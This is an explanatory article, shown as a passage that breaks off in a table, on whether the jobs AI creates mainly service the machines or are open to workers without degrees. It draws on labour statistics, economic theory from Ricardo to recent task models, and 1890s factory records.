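# New jobs created by AI: servicing the machines or open to ordinary workers

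## What it means to service AI, and what makes a job open to ordinary workers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need a person, such as recognising speech, driving a car or drafting a letter. Like earlier machines, it ends some jobs and creates others, which vary widely. Engineers design AI systems, and other people label the examples those systems learn from. Electricians wire the buildings that house the computers. Nurses and clerks do familiar work with a new tool. There may also be jobs in clinics, shops and private homes that seem unconnected with AI but exist because it lowered some prices or raised some people's incomes, and the extra money was spent there.

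Whether a job involves servicing AI and whether ordinary workers can get it are separate questions, though the common worry that new jobs will go only to people who look after the machines combines them. Someone who draws boxes around pedestrians in photographs for a driverless-car company is servicing AI, and can learn to do so in a day or so. A veterinarian who opens a second practice because pet owners have more to spend has a job unrelated to AI, but needed most of a decade to qualify. A forecast that AI will create many jobs, whether in AI or elsewhere, therefore doesn't show who can get them.

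### What the job does

The main task in a *servicing job* is to build, train, install, maintain or supervise AI systems or the equipment they run on. In a *user job*, a worker such as a nurse or bookkeeper uses AI to produce something else. An *indirect job* exists because AI raised incomes, cut prices or shifted demand, and involves neither servicing nor using AI.

A job counts as servicing AI when the employer is paying for a better or safer AI system. A bookkeeper who checks the entries an AI tool has made is supervising it in the everyday sense, and more and more office work looks like this. But if the employer is paying for a correct set of books, the bookkeeper holds a user job, however much of the day is spent checking the tool's entries.

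### Who can enter it

An *ordinary worker*, or non-specialist, is someone without a bachelor's degree (usually four years in the US) or earlier specialist experience. An *accessible job* is one they could enter after at most about a year of training.

The one-year line roughly matches a division in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which sorts them into five "job zones" by the preparation they need. Accessible jobs are roughly those in zones one and two, such as dishwasher, security guard and dental laboratory technician, which take between a few days and a year of on-the-job training. Zone three usually requires vocational school, an associate's degree or an apprenticeship. Most zone-four occupations require a bachelor's degree, and most in zone five require graduate school.

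A technology could create millions of jobs and still shut out more than half of the workforce if those jobs required a bachelor's degree. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 76.9 million of the 144.1 million employed people aged 25 or over in the United States, or 53%, had no bachelor's degree in October 2026. Among all workers aged 16 or over, the share is about 58%, based on the Bureau's 2025 averages, though some of the youngest are students working toward a degree. For the whole population aged 16 or over, including retired people, it is 64%. Not all of the 76.9 million are ordinary workers in the strict sense, since a master electrician without a degree is a specialist.

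Existing jobs provide a baseline for judging new ones. HRD's *Jobs requiring no formal credential now employ nearly a quarter* reports an analysis of official wage statistics by the hospitality job platform OysterLink. It found that 24.1% of American jobs are in occupations that typically need no credential, and another 35.2% are in occupations that typically need a high school diploma. The accessible share must be lower than the combined 59%, because jobs that need a diploma often also require a long apprenticeship. Still, if far fewer than half of the jobs AI creates were accessible, AI would probably be making the labour market harder to enter than it already is.

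A job that ordinary workers could enter may still go to someone else, because hiring also depends on who else applies. In the first quarter of 2026, 41.5% of recent college graduates held jobs that do not require a bachelor's degree, as Quartz (2026) reported from Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures, so an accessible job may well go to a graduate. Dropping a degree requirement often makes little difference to who is hired. The Minnesota Star Tribune cites a report by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, which found that fewer than 40% of employers that had removed degree requirements over the previous decade had significantly changed whom they hired.

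### The two questions together

Crossing the three kinds of job with the two answers on entry gives six cells, and every one of them has real occupants.

| | Open to ordinary workers | Closed to ordinary workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Servicing** | Basic data labeller | AI researcher |
| **User** | Call-centre agent who works from an AI tool's suggested replies | Physician who uses AI to read scans |
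| **Indirect** | Home-care worker for families whose incomes have risen | Veterinarian for owners who now spend more on their pets |

*Data labelling*, also called annotation or AI training, is paid work marking, writing, ranking or correcting the examples developers use to train or test AI. The word "basic" is in the table because data labelling includes both marking pedestrians, which is open to nearly anyone, and correcting a model's answers in organic chemistry, which is closed to nearly everyone. Computer and information research scientists, at the other end of the servicing row, are clearly not ordinary workers in this sense. O*NET's *IP Career Listings* place them in job zone five, alongside physicists and veterinarians.

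User jobs are less open than they look. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 67% of workers with a bachelor's degree reported using AI at work, against half or fewer of those who had stopped at high school or left college without a degree. The gap may reflect the jobs people already hold more than any difficulty with the tools, so it is better evidence about who has a user job than about who could do one.

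### What to count

A *task* is a single activity within a job, such as marking an essay or fitting a socket. An *occupation* is a family of jobs with similar tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines an occupation's duties as the major tasks its members usually perform. Government statisticians group workers by the work they do and the skills and training it requires. The Census Bureau uses people's own written descriptions of their jobs to sort the whole American workforce into 569 broad occupational categories, each of which may include many job titles.

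*New work* means job titles that appear for the first time in an official occupation list, or the tasks those titles stand for. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) use the Census Bureau's index of titles, where "artificial intelligence specialist" first appeared in the 2000 edition and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. They call titles that arose from a new technology, such as wind turbine erector and database administrator, *technology-linked new work*. Other new titles have different origins. They attribute "mental health aide", which first appeared in 1970, to changes in tastes, incomes or population.

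New work means work under new job titles, so it can leave out jobs that a technology creates. If AI companies' building plans bring ten thousand more electricians into work, AI has created ten thousand jobs but no new work, because "electrician" is an old title. Technology-linked new work also differs from servicing work, because it includes people who use a new technology as well as people who keep it going.

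Economists use *displacement* to mean machines taking over tasks that people did, and *reinstatement* to mean new tasks appearing for people to do. As an example of displacement, Autor and colleagues cite the American telephone company AT&T, which introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940. In the cities that adopted it, the number of local telephone operators fell by 50 to 80% within a decade.

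Lastly, *gross job creation* is the number of jobs added, and *net job creation* is the number added minus the number lost. Gross creation can far exceed net creation even in an uneventful period. Between September and December 2025, private employers in the United States added 7.8 million jobs and shed 7.2 million, for a net gain of 593,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. People who say that AI has created some number of jobs are nearly always giving a gross figure, which is compatible with a net loss.

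### Three awkward cases

Definitions like these look tidy until somebody tries to sort actual people with them.

An electrician who wires a data centre, a building full of computers, is servicing AI if those computers run AI, because the electrician is installing equipment that AI runs on. The same building may also store bank records, and the same electrician may be wiring a hospital a few months later. "Servicing" therefore describes a particular job rather than an occupation. Occupational statistics don't identify these jobs, because the Census Bureau has one code for electricians, wherever they work.

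Electricians show that a job can require no degree and still not be open to everyone. They don't need a bachelor's degree, but they do need three or four years of apprenticeship or several years of vocational training, and often a licence. This puts them in job zone three, and the one-year rule counts the job as closed. The apprentice's post, though, is open from the first week. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC User Guide*, which describes the 2000 edition of the government's occupational classification, places apprentices with the trade they are learning but gives helpers their own category. Someone using only occupation totals would therefore find the electricians' helpers but miss the apprentices.

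A teacher who now checks essays for AI use has a new task because of AI, but the job already existed. It is not a servicing job, because the teacher mainly teaches and checking essays does not maintain an AI system. It counts as a user job if the teacher runs the essays through detection software that relies on AI. If the teacher only reads more suspiciously, the job falls outside all three kinds, because it would exist without AI. If a school hired an extra person to interview pupils about their essays, with no software involved, that would be an indirect job, because AI shifted the demand.

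A count of jobs therefore misses whatever AI adds to existing jobs. The omission could be large, and it could make the new work look either more or less open to ordinary workers than it is. The teacher needs a degree, but a school secretary or a warehouse clerk can also take on new tasks.

In a pilot scheme in Atlanta, gig workers are paid to close the doors of robotaxis, or self-driving taxis. When a passenger leaves the door of a Waymo car ajar, the car cannot move until somebody shuts it (Euronews, 2026), so Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash alert delivery drivers nearby. Fortune (2026) described an offer that started at $6.25, with a top payment of $24. 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars* reported a case of around $10.

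Shutting a door left open on a Waymo taxi is servicing, since the whole task is to get an AI-driven machine working again, and almost anyone can do it. But it may not count as a job. It takes minutes, and the person doing it delivers food for a living, so by main task the worker is still a delivery driver. The task is also hardly new, since a human taxi driver would have shut the door. It is left over from a job whose main task the machine has taken, and Waymo expects its future vehicles to have automated doors. Counting such tasks as jobs would inflate the number of servicing jobs open to ordinary workers.

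### An early forecast: trainers, explainers and sustainers

The best-known early attempt to name the jobs AI would create named almost only jobs servicing AI. *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create* (Wilson, Daugherty and Morini-Bianzino, 2017), published in the magazine MIT Sloan Management Review, drew on a study by the consulting firm Accenture of more than 1,000 large companies that were already using or testing AI. It predicted three categories of new job. Trainers would teach AI systems how to behave. An "empathy trainer", for example, would correct a digital assistant that answered an upset customer badly. Explainers would help managers understand the systems' decisions, for instance by performing an "autopsy" on an algorithm that had gone wrong. Sustainers would watch for unintended harm, such as a credit system that discriminates against people from certain districts.

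Every role on their list involves working directly with AI systems. They named no home-care workers or electricians, and they gave no head counts for any role. Wilson later widened the scheme to include user jobs, telling Warwick Business School of six recurring job categories in which either people help machines or AI helps people. Indirect jobs are still missing, perhaps because a study of companies that use AI is unlikely to find them.

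Daugherty and Wilson expected entry requirements to vary. An empathy trainer might need only a high school education, some natural empathy and an in-house course, while an ethics compliance manager would probably need an advanced degree. In a later conversation, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Revisiting the Jobs Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, they added that scientific and technical skills were not required, and that the burden of training should shift from employees to employers.

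But non-technical jobs are not necessarily open to ordinary workers. Wilson told Warwick that many trainers had a background in the humanities or drama, which in practice often means a degree. A more recent advertisement on Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, is for a job very similar to the empathy trainer of 2017. The employer wants emotionally intelligent people to write example conversations and judge a model's replies. It does not require experience with AI, but it does look for experience in writing, coaching, counselling or behavioural science. An ordinary worker might get the job, but would be competing with psychology graduates.

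The philosopher Samir Chopra raised a different objection within weeks of the forecast. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates?*, Chopra (2017) argued that nothing in the three job descriptions made a human indispensable. People were training the empathy system, which would then teach other assistants. The software that helped an analyst find the cause of a bad decision could in time find it alone. Human roles in running AI, Chopra wrote, "are diminishing, not increasing". The later advertisement for trainers suggests that this was premature, at least for that role, though one advertisement does not show how many such jobs there are or how long they will last. The robotaxi door fits the argument better. The argument applies most strongly to servicing jobs, because their whole purpose is to supply what the machine still lacks. AI systems learning to train themselves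 would not eliminate a home-care job that exists because a family has more money; that would take a machine that can do the caring.

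## What economic theory predicts about who gets the new jobs

Chopra suspected that people who service AI would gradually make themselves unnecessary. A much older argument is that, for a given amount of output, there must be fewer jobs servicing a machine than the machine removes. A firm buys a labour-saving machine to cut its costs. If building, minding and repairing the machine took as much labour as it saved, at the same wages, the firm would save nothing and wouldn't buy it.

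This argument holds unless lower prices lead people to buy much more of the product, or the new jobs pay less than the old ones. It also covers only one industry at a time, so it leaves out whatever people buy with the money they save.

### Ricardo and Marx on machinery

The English economist David Ricardo at first thought that machinery did workers no lasting harm. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he imagined machinery that lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, while people buy only twice as many. Some stocking-makers lose their jobs, but their employers still have money to invest and use it to hire them to make something else.

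In a chapter he added to the third edition, Ricardo withdrew this. In his new example, a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages one year sets half his workers to build a machine. Nobody loses a job that year, but the workers produce only half the usual food and other necessities. Once the capitalist has taken his normal £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for wages. The next year he can employ fewer than half as many people, though his profit is unchanged. The job losses come only after the machine is built, so a count taken during the building would miss them.

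Ricardo didn't think job losses from machinery had to be permanent. He reasoned that cheaper goods make saving easier, savings become new capital, and new capital employs people. He also expected the rich to hire more servants, which today would count as indirect jobs open to ordinary workers.

Karl Marx put the cost-saving argument most clearly. If a machine takes as much labour to make as it saves, he wrote in *Capital Volume One*, there is "nothing but a transposition of labour". Using figures from a lecture on the Lancashire cotton industry, he calculated that spinning 366 pounds of cotton took 27,000 hours on spinning wheels and 150 hours on steam-driven spindles. The 150 hours leave out the labour that built the spindles and the engine. But a mill spun that much cotton every week with two and a half workers, so building the machinery would have had to take nearly 27,000 hours of labour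 for every week it lasted to cancel the saving.

Marx also saw that pay complicates the argument, because employers compare a machine's price with the wages it saves, not the hours of labour. American inventors had produced a stone-breaking machine that the English did not use, because English stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. Conversely, a machine that replaces one well-paid craftsman with two low-paid minders can save its owner money while adding a job.

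### The argument in numbers

Suppose that the old way of making something used only labour and cost 1 per unit. The new way costs c per unit, and a share L of that cost goes on labour, including the people who build the machine, tend it and still do what it cannot. If every worker earns the same wage under both methods, each unit now needs L × c times as much labour as before. For example, if unit cost halves and labour makes up 60% of the new cost, each unit needs 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the old labour.

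But if prices follow costs, the product is now cheaper and people buy more of it. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand, e. With a constant elasticity, a price that falls to a fraction c multiplies sales by c^(−e). Multiplying the labour per unit by the new sales gives the change in jobs in and around the product:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = L × c^(1−e)

For all the jobs to be kept, e must be at least 1 + ln L ÷ ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. With c = 0.5 and L = 0.6, that is about 1.74, so a 1% fall in price would have to raise sales by about 1.74%. The table shows the number of jobs as a multiple of the old number, with L held at 0.6.

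| Elasticity of demand | Cost falls 10% (c = 0.9) | Cost halves (c = 0.5) | Cost falls 90% (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 6.00 |

At an elasticity of 1, buyers spend as much on the product as before, and since labour now gets only 60% of that, 60% of the jobs remain. A bigger cost saving destroys more jobs if elasticity is below 1 and is better for employment if it is above 1. Even above 1, a small saving reduces employment unless demand is very elastic. If a machine cuts costs by only a tenth, elasticity must be nearly 6 to keep everyone in work. The formula also applies to Ricardo's stockings. Quadrupled output per worker means c = 0.25, doubled sales mean e = 0.5, and if labour is still the only cost then L = 1, so half the stocking-makers lose their jobs.

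If the new jobs pay only a fraction v of the old wage, the same money employs more people, and the formula becomes L × c^(1−e) ÷ v. In the table's middle case, where cost halves and the elasticity is 1, employment rises by 20% if the new jobs pay half as much as the old ones, but workers together earn 40% less. The number of servicing jobs could therefore rise only because they pay less.

The formula leaves out jobs created elsewhere in the economy, which may be most of the new jobs. Suppose buyers used to spend £100 on the product, all of which went to workers. If the cost halves and the elasticity is 0.5, they now spend about £71. Workers in and around the product receive £42, the owners of machines and other inputs receive £28, and buyers have £29 left over. Owners and buyers then spend or invest that £57, which supports many indirect jobs if it goes to restaurant meals and home care,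 but fewer if it goes to more machines.

Textbooks usually say that this spending always makes up the difference. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss mocked the opposite belief, that there is a fixed amount of work to share out, as the "theory of the Lump of Labour". Autor and colleagues trace the textbook view to standard consumer theory, in which higher productivity gives people more to spend and their wants have no limit. They point out that demand for labour then keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of national income stays constant, and that in the United States this share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s.

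### New tasks as a counterweight

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but firms also invent new versions of tasks in which people have the advantage, and these bring workers back into production.

Suppose customers spend the same amount on each of 100 tasks, and people do 60 of them. Labour then receives 60% of income. If machines take over 10 of those tasks, labour's share drops to 50%, and workers' total pay falls unless output grows by at least a fifth. If 10 new tasks for people then replace 10 old ones done by machines, labour's share returns to 60%.

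Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, conclude that the threat to work comes not from "brilliant" automation but from machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, because these displace workers without making anybody much richer. This is the problem in the table's first column, extended to the whole economy. Applying their model to American industries, they attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

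In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation raises output more than wages. This makes labour relatively cheap, so firms profit more from inventing new tasks for people. But in a plain-language brief, Acemoglu and Restrepo warned that nothing guarantees this force is strong enough to offset automation. If machines become cheap enough relative to wages, the economy in their model ends up automating every task. In the simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if no new tasks follow AI, and at about 60% if new tasks balance automation. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast, since the strength of reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people, is an input to the simulation.

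In this theory, a new task can be servicing a machine, using one or doing something unrelated, as long as people do it better or more cheaply than machines, so the theory doesn't predict servicing jobs in particular. In a version with more and less skilled workers, the more skilled get the new tasks at first because they are better at unfamiliar work, and inequality rises while new tasks are arriving. Less skilled workers catch up as the tasks become familiar, which can stop inequality from growing indefinitely.

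### Standardization

*Competing engines of growth* (Acemoglu, Gancia and Zilibotti, 2010) models what economists call standardization, in which firms pay to adapt a new good that only skilled workers can make so that unskilled workers can make it too. In the model, growth is fastest when standardization happens at a moderate speed. If it is too slow, scarce skilled workers keep making old goods. If it is too fast, competitors take the inventor's profits so early that inventing is no longer worthwhile.

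Who gets the new jobs should therefore change as a technology ages. In its first years, the jobs it creates should look closed to ordinary workers, but this is weak evidence about who will hold them 20 years later. Job advertisements for earlier technologies do show employers asking for less schooling over time, and Autor and colleagues found that the extra pay in new kinds of work shrinks as the work ages.

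A task simple enough for an ordinary worker may also be simple enough for a machine. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) describes this happening to the factory and office jobs of the early twentieth century. Mass production created work for people with a high school diploma by breaking complicated crafts into steps that management wrote down. Much of that work later went to computers, which are good at following written steps. AI can learn from examples, so even some tasks that nobody has written down are no longer protected from automation. A new task could now pass directly from specialists to machines without ever employing ordinary workers. Standardization theory doesn't rule this out, because it compares only skilled and unskilled people, not machines.

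### Why open jobs pay little

Ordinary workers may get the new jobs but be disappointed by the pay, because a skill earns extra pay only when the job needs it and few people have it. Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who help people across busy roads. Both make quick, life-or-death decisions to prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could work as crossing guards tomorrow, while a crossing guard would need years of training to become a controller.

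In Autor's account, computers pushed pay down in jobs that they could not do. Cleaning, food service and personal care were hard to automate but open to nearly everyone, so clerks and factory workers displaced by computers competed for that work.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) turned the point about scarcity into a general model. In the model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over. The hardest remaining task determines who can enter. If a machine takes over that task, people with less training can do the job, so more of them enter and pay falls compared with other jobs. If the machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.

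Bookkeeping and accounting clerks did routine work that computers could take over, and so did stock clerks. The bookkeeping and accounting clerks were left with solving problems and making decisions, while the stock clerks were left with counting, weighing and shelving.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
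| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations over the same period, so the two cases are unlikely to be a coincidence. They scored how expert each task was from the words in its official description, treating rare words that belong to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, as signs of specialist work. They acknowledge that accounting jobs may instead have been lost because customers already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming an elasticity above 1, the threshold at which the effects in the table of jobs reverse.

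Anyone can learn an accessible job within about a year, so its skills can hardly stay scarce for long. If a new occupation pays very well, the most likely reason is that few people can do it. New AI jobs therefore tend not to be both open to everyone and well paid.

A job open to ordinary workers can still pay more than it used to if the whole economy is getting richer, because the pay changes in Autor and Thompson's account are relative to the average. They also found that occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both jobs and pay, whatever happened to the level of expertise. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, employers can use automation either to concentrate a job on its expert tasks or to make the job easier to enter.

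Autor describes a more hopeful possibility, though he doesn't forecast it. Computers made experts more valuable by making information easier to get. AI might instead guide less expert people through difficult decisions, so that they could do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and programmers. They would earn more, and those services would become cheaper. But Autor has in mind workers who already have relevant training, and warns that a tool is useless or dangerous without it, as a pneumatic nail gun is in the hands of a home hobbyist. A nurse could move up in this way, while a home-care worker with no medical training probably couldn't, so AI of this sort would mainly help workers in the middle of the skill range.

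### If AI can do the new tasks too

All these theories assume that people will be better than machines at something new. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, dispute that new tasks are really new. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what result is wanted, drafting an instruction, reading the response and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. If new jobs only rearrange old mental operations, an AI that has mastered those operations can do any new job as soon as it appears, including servicing AI.

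Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. If that amount has no upper limit, and enough work lies at the difficult end, people will always have something to do and wages may rise forever. If the finite capacity of the human brain sets a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also collapse earlier, if machines take over so many tasks that the remaining ones can't employ everyone. The surplus workers then have to compete with machines and accept pay equal to what the machines would cost. In one of their scenarios, AI quickly automates much office work but leaves many harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has built up enough machinery to make workers scarce again.

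Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes the task model to the same extreme. He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which is valuable but not essential to growth. In his model AI systems eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. He suggests that bottlenecks might include producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, and that supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and customer support. He doesn't classify the servicing of AI, but keeping computers and their power supply running looks much more like a bottleneck. If so, the jobs that last would be indirect ones, and some of them, such as waiting tables, would be open to ordinary workers.

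Workers would not share much in the growth, however. If the computing needed to do an hour of a waiter's work cost $30, no waiter could earn more than $30 an hour, because restaurants would use the machine instead. Pay would stop rising with output, and labour's share of national income would shrink towards zero.

Ricardo's theory of trade suggests that people could specialize in whatever AI is least good at, just as two countries both gain by specializing even if one is better at everything. Restrepo argues that this can't last for bottleneck work, meaning the essential parts of production. If people did that work, their fixed number would limit an economy that could otherwise grow by adding computers, so it would become worthwhile to use computers for that work too.

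Other replies challenge the premise that machines can replace all work. Korinek and Suh allow for "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them, and find that wages would keep growing if there were enough of these jobs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add athletes, whose struggle spectators pay to see. Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers is very strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. The preference may be stronger in football than in medicine, and nobody knows how many jobs resemble football in this respect.

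Thompson and colleagues also argue that automation may be possible long before it is worth paying for. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In 2025 they also noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, was 16%, and suggested that matching people might need vastly more computing. Later models have scored far above 16%. Cost may still delay automation, but the delay now looks less certain for work that needs only reasoning.

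Even in Restrepo's model, workers as a group end up earning at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to and pay themselves the old wages. Thompson and colleagues consider this gain "much less assured". The argument compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers have already benefited from partial automation. It also concerns total wages, so many people could still lose. Restrepo grants that the argument fails if the zone must compete with AI for something scarce, such as land or energy. Ricardo described a similar case two centuries ago, in which a farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would earn more by feeding the food of fifty of them to horses.

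## Work records from steam factories, cars and computers

Theory does not settle how much of the work that comes with a new technology is servicing the machines, but older technologies offer some evidence. American officials timed factory work task by task in the 1890s, when steam-powered machines were replacing hand tools, and census staff have counted drivers, mechanics and office workers for more than a century. Nobody collected these figures to separate servicing jobs from user jobs and indirect jobs, so sorting them relies on job titles and task descriptions, and some cases are arguable.

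### The same goods made by hand and by machine

In 1894 the US Congress asked Carroll D. Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, to investigate how machinery affected workers and the cost of production. Wright's agents looked for pairs of producers who made the same article, one with traditional hand tools and the other with power-driven machines. For each producer they listed every task in order, with the tools, the workers' occupations and the time taken. They then matched the hand tasks to the corresponding machine tasks. Their report, *Hand and Machine Labor* (1899), covered 672 goods in almost 1,600 pages, and Wright admitted that he had found no way to add up the results.

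Economic historians made little use of the tables until they could digitize them. *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) analyses 610 pairs of manufacturers that together carried out 7,152 hand tasks and 12,473 machine tasks.

One of the goods was 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. A shoemaker working alone made them in 72 tasks. The factory made 1,500 pairs in 173 tasks, 80 of which used steam power. The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a wooden last, the form on which a shoe takes its shape. Carving took 54 minutes a pair, or about 90 hours for all 100. The factory bought standard lasts from suppliers and used them for thousands of pairs. Selecting and sorting leather was one task for the shoemaker and eight for the factory, because the parts of a factory shoe no longer came from a single hide.

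Some of the factory's tasks had no equivalent in the workshop, such as keeping the shoemaking machines in order, maintaining the steam engine and feeding its boiler. Across all 610 pairs, a third of the factories' tasks were new in this sense, but most were short and together they took only 16% of working time.

| Origin of the factory's tasks | Share of tasks | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
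| Matched one hand task | 46% | 56% |
| Split, merged or rearranged from hand tasks | 21% | 28% |
| New | 33% | 16% |

Engineers, who ran the steam engines, and firemen, who stoked the boilers, accounted for 15% of the new tasks. Supervising workers and inspecting, finishing or packing goods accounted for about 20%. Since a third of all factory tasks were new, the first group made up about 5% of all tasks (0.334 × 0.15) and the second nearly 7%.

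The median factory worker did one task, so shares of tasks are a rough guide to shares of jobs. Shares of time are a better guide, and by that measure tending the engine was probably less than 5% of the work. If engineers and firemen had the same share of the time spent on new tasks as of the new tasks themselves, they did about 2.4% of the work.

These figures leave out the mechanics who repaired the production machines, so total servicing was larger. Production workers also did some of the servicing. Many weavers, for example, stayed on after power looms arrived, but spent more of their time dealing with mechanical faults and watching several looms at once. Still, all the new tasks together, including supervision and packing, took only 16% of working time, so factory jobs that existed only to keep the machinery running must have taken less.

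### Fewer hours per shoe, many more shoes

On average, the factories needed about a seventh of the labour that hand producers did, or about 14 hours for a good that took 100 hours to make by hand. Roughly 2 of those 14 hours went on new tasks, while hand workers had spent 3 of their 100 hours on tasks that the factory dropped. So for a fixed quantity of goods, the new tasks added slightly less work than the dropped tasks had required, and far less than the 80-odd hours saved on the tasks that remained.

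Atack and colleagues nevertheless conclude that new tasks raised the demand for labour, because they took up a share of factory time five times as large as the dropped tasks' share of hand time. But factories needed only 14 hours for the same output that took 100 hours by hand, so the conclusion holds only because factories sold far more than workshops had. On these averages, output had to rise by about 40% before new tasks employed more people than the dropped ones had, and sevenfold before total hours returned to their earlier level.

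Employment in American manufacturing grew enormously over the century. The machines were only part of the reason, because population growth and better transport also increased sales. Most of the work in the new factories was ordinary production for a much larger market, and few workers serviced the steam engine.

### What the 1899 report leaves out

Wright's agents sought out factories with the "most modern" methods rather than choosing producers at random, according to Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) in *Mechanization Takes Command?*. Only about a quarter of the hand figures date from the 1890s. The rest came from older records or from people who had once done the work, and one went back to 1813. If the sample's gap between hand and machine methods had been typical, output per worker in manufacturing would have grown by about 1.8% a year over the century, but the best estimate of the actual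 rate is 1.5%. The sample therefore probably overstates the time saved, though not greatly.

The report covers work inside the factory, which is a more serious problem for anyone counting servicing jobs. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2020), in *'Mechanization Takes Command'*, point out that machines created a demand for labour to build, install and maintain them. People who built steam engines or sewing machines worked for other firms, and Wright's agents traced only some of what a factory bought. The makers of standard lasts are mostly missing for the same reason. Marx's cost argument limits the number of machine-makers, but with 86 hours saved out of every 100, the limit is very high.

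Fuel may have been a bigger omission. In 1910 the Census Bureau counted 111,000 stationary firemen, who tended boilers outside trains and ships. Mines of every kind had 907,000 operatives and labourers that year. Much of what they dug was not used for factory steam, and railways and households burned a good deal of the coal. But supplying fuel for the engines could easily have employed more people than tending them did.

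The report also leaves out goods that nobody had made by hand, such as bicycles. Every job in a bicycle factory was new, and most were in production.

### Who did the factory work

Much of the work that craftsmen had done passed to people with less training. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode sorted the 1,703 job titles in the 1899 report into four skill levels and compared 4,398 operations that existed in both hand workshops and factories. On average, craftsmen and a few white-collar workers accounted for 44% of the time spent on an operation in the workshops and 13% in the factories. Less skilled workers took a larger share in 36% of the operations, and in 30% they took over completely.

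Census officials classed most of them as semi-skilled operatives. Alba Edwards, who devised the classification, defined these as workers who needed "only a short period or no period of preliminary training", so their jobs were accessible under the one-year rule.

Machines were only a small part of the reason these jobs opened to less skilled workers. Factory owners chose which tasks to mechanize, so a simple comparison of powered and unpowered tasks could mislead. A member of the research team who knew the history of technology therefore went through a list of activities, such as cutting, sewing, overseeing and marking, and identified those that could have been mechanized by the end of the century, without looking at the 1899 report. Atack and colleagues used these judgments as a source of variation that did not depend on the owners' choices. They estimate that power-driven machinery raised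 the chance of an operation passing to less skilled workers by about 10 percentage points. Since 55% of the operations used such machinery, mechanization accounts for 5.6 of the 36 points, or about 16% of the de-skilling.

Splitting up the work mattered more than mechanization. The average worker did nearly half of the operations on a good in the hand workshops and 9% in the factories. In a second analysis, this difference accounted for 46% of the de-skilling and larger production runs for 17%, while the share due to mechanization fell to 8%. Atack and colleagues don't claim that these shares are causal. But less skilled workers completely replaced skilled ones even in a quarter of the operations without power-driven machinery, compared with a third of the mechanized ones.

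A factory owner could therefore open jobs to ordinary workers by reorganizing the work, with or without a new machine. Access to the jobs around a technology depends partly on how employers divide tasks, which the technology doesn't determine.

The comparison covers only operations that hand workers had also done, so it doesn't show who got the new tasks, including servicing the machines. In later classifications, census staff put stationary engineers among the craftsmen and stationary firemen among the operatives. This suggests that ordinary workers could probably get work shovelling coal into the boiler but not looking after the engine. Some displaced craftsmen also moved into repair work. Village blacksmiths who could no longer compete with factory-made ploughs and rakes either turned to mending such tools or went out of business.

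Factory jobs open to ordinary workers lasted for several generations. Operatives, a group that includes factory workers, drivers and miners, made up 15.7% of American workers in 1910 and 20.1% in 1950. By 2000 automation, imports and better management had cut their share to 10.4%. This fits Autor's account of the rise and fall of mass-production jobs.

### Cars: more drivers than makers and menders

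The table uses Census Bureau counts, in thousands, to show how many people worked in, on and around cars, since no one timed the car industry's work as Wright's agents had timed shoemaking. The groupings are approximate, because car factories also employed toolmakers, foremen and clerks whom the census counted in other categories.

| Kind of work | Occupation | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
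| Making and repairing | Car-factory operatives and labourers | 208 | 294 | 279 | 422 |
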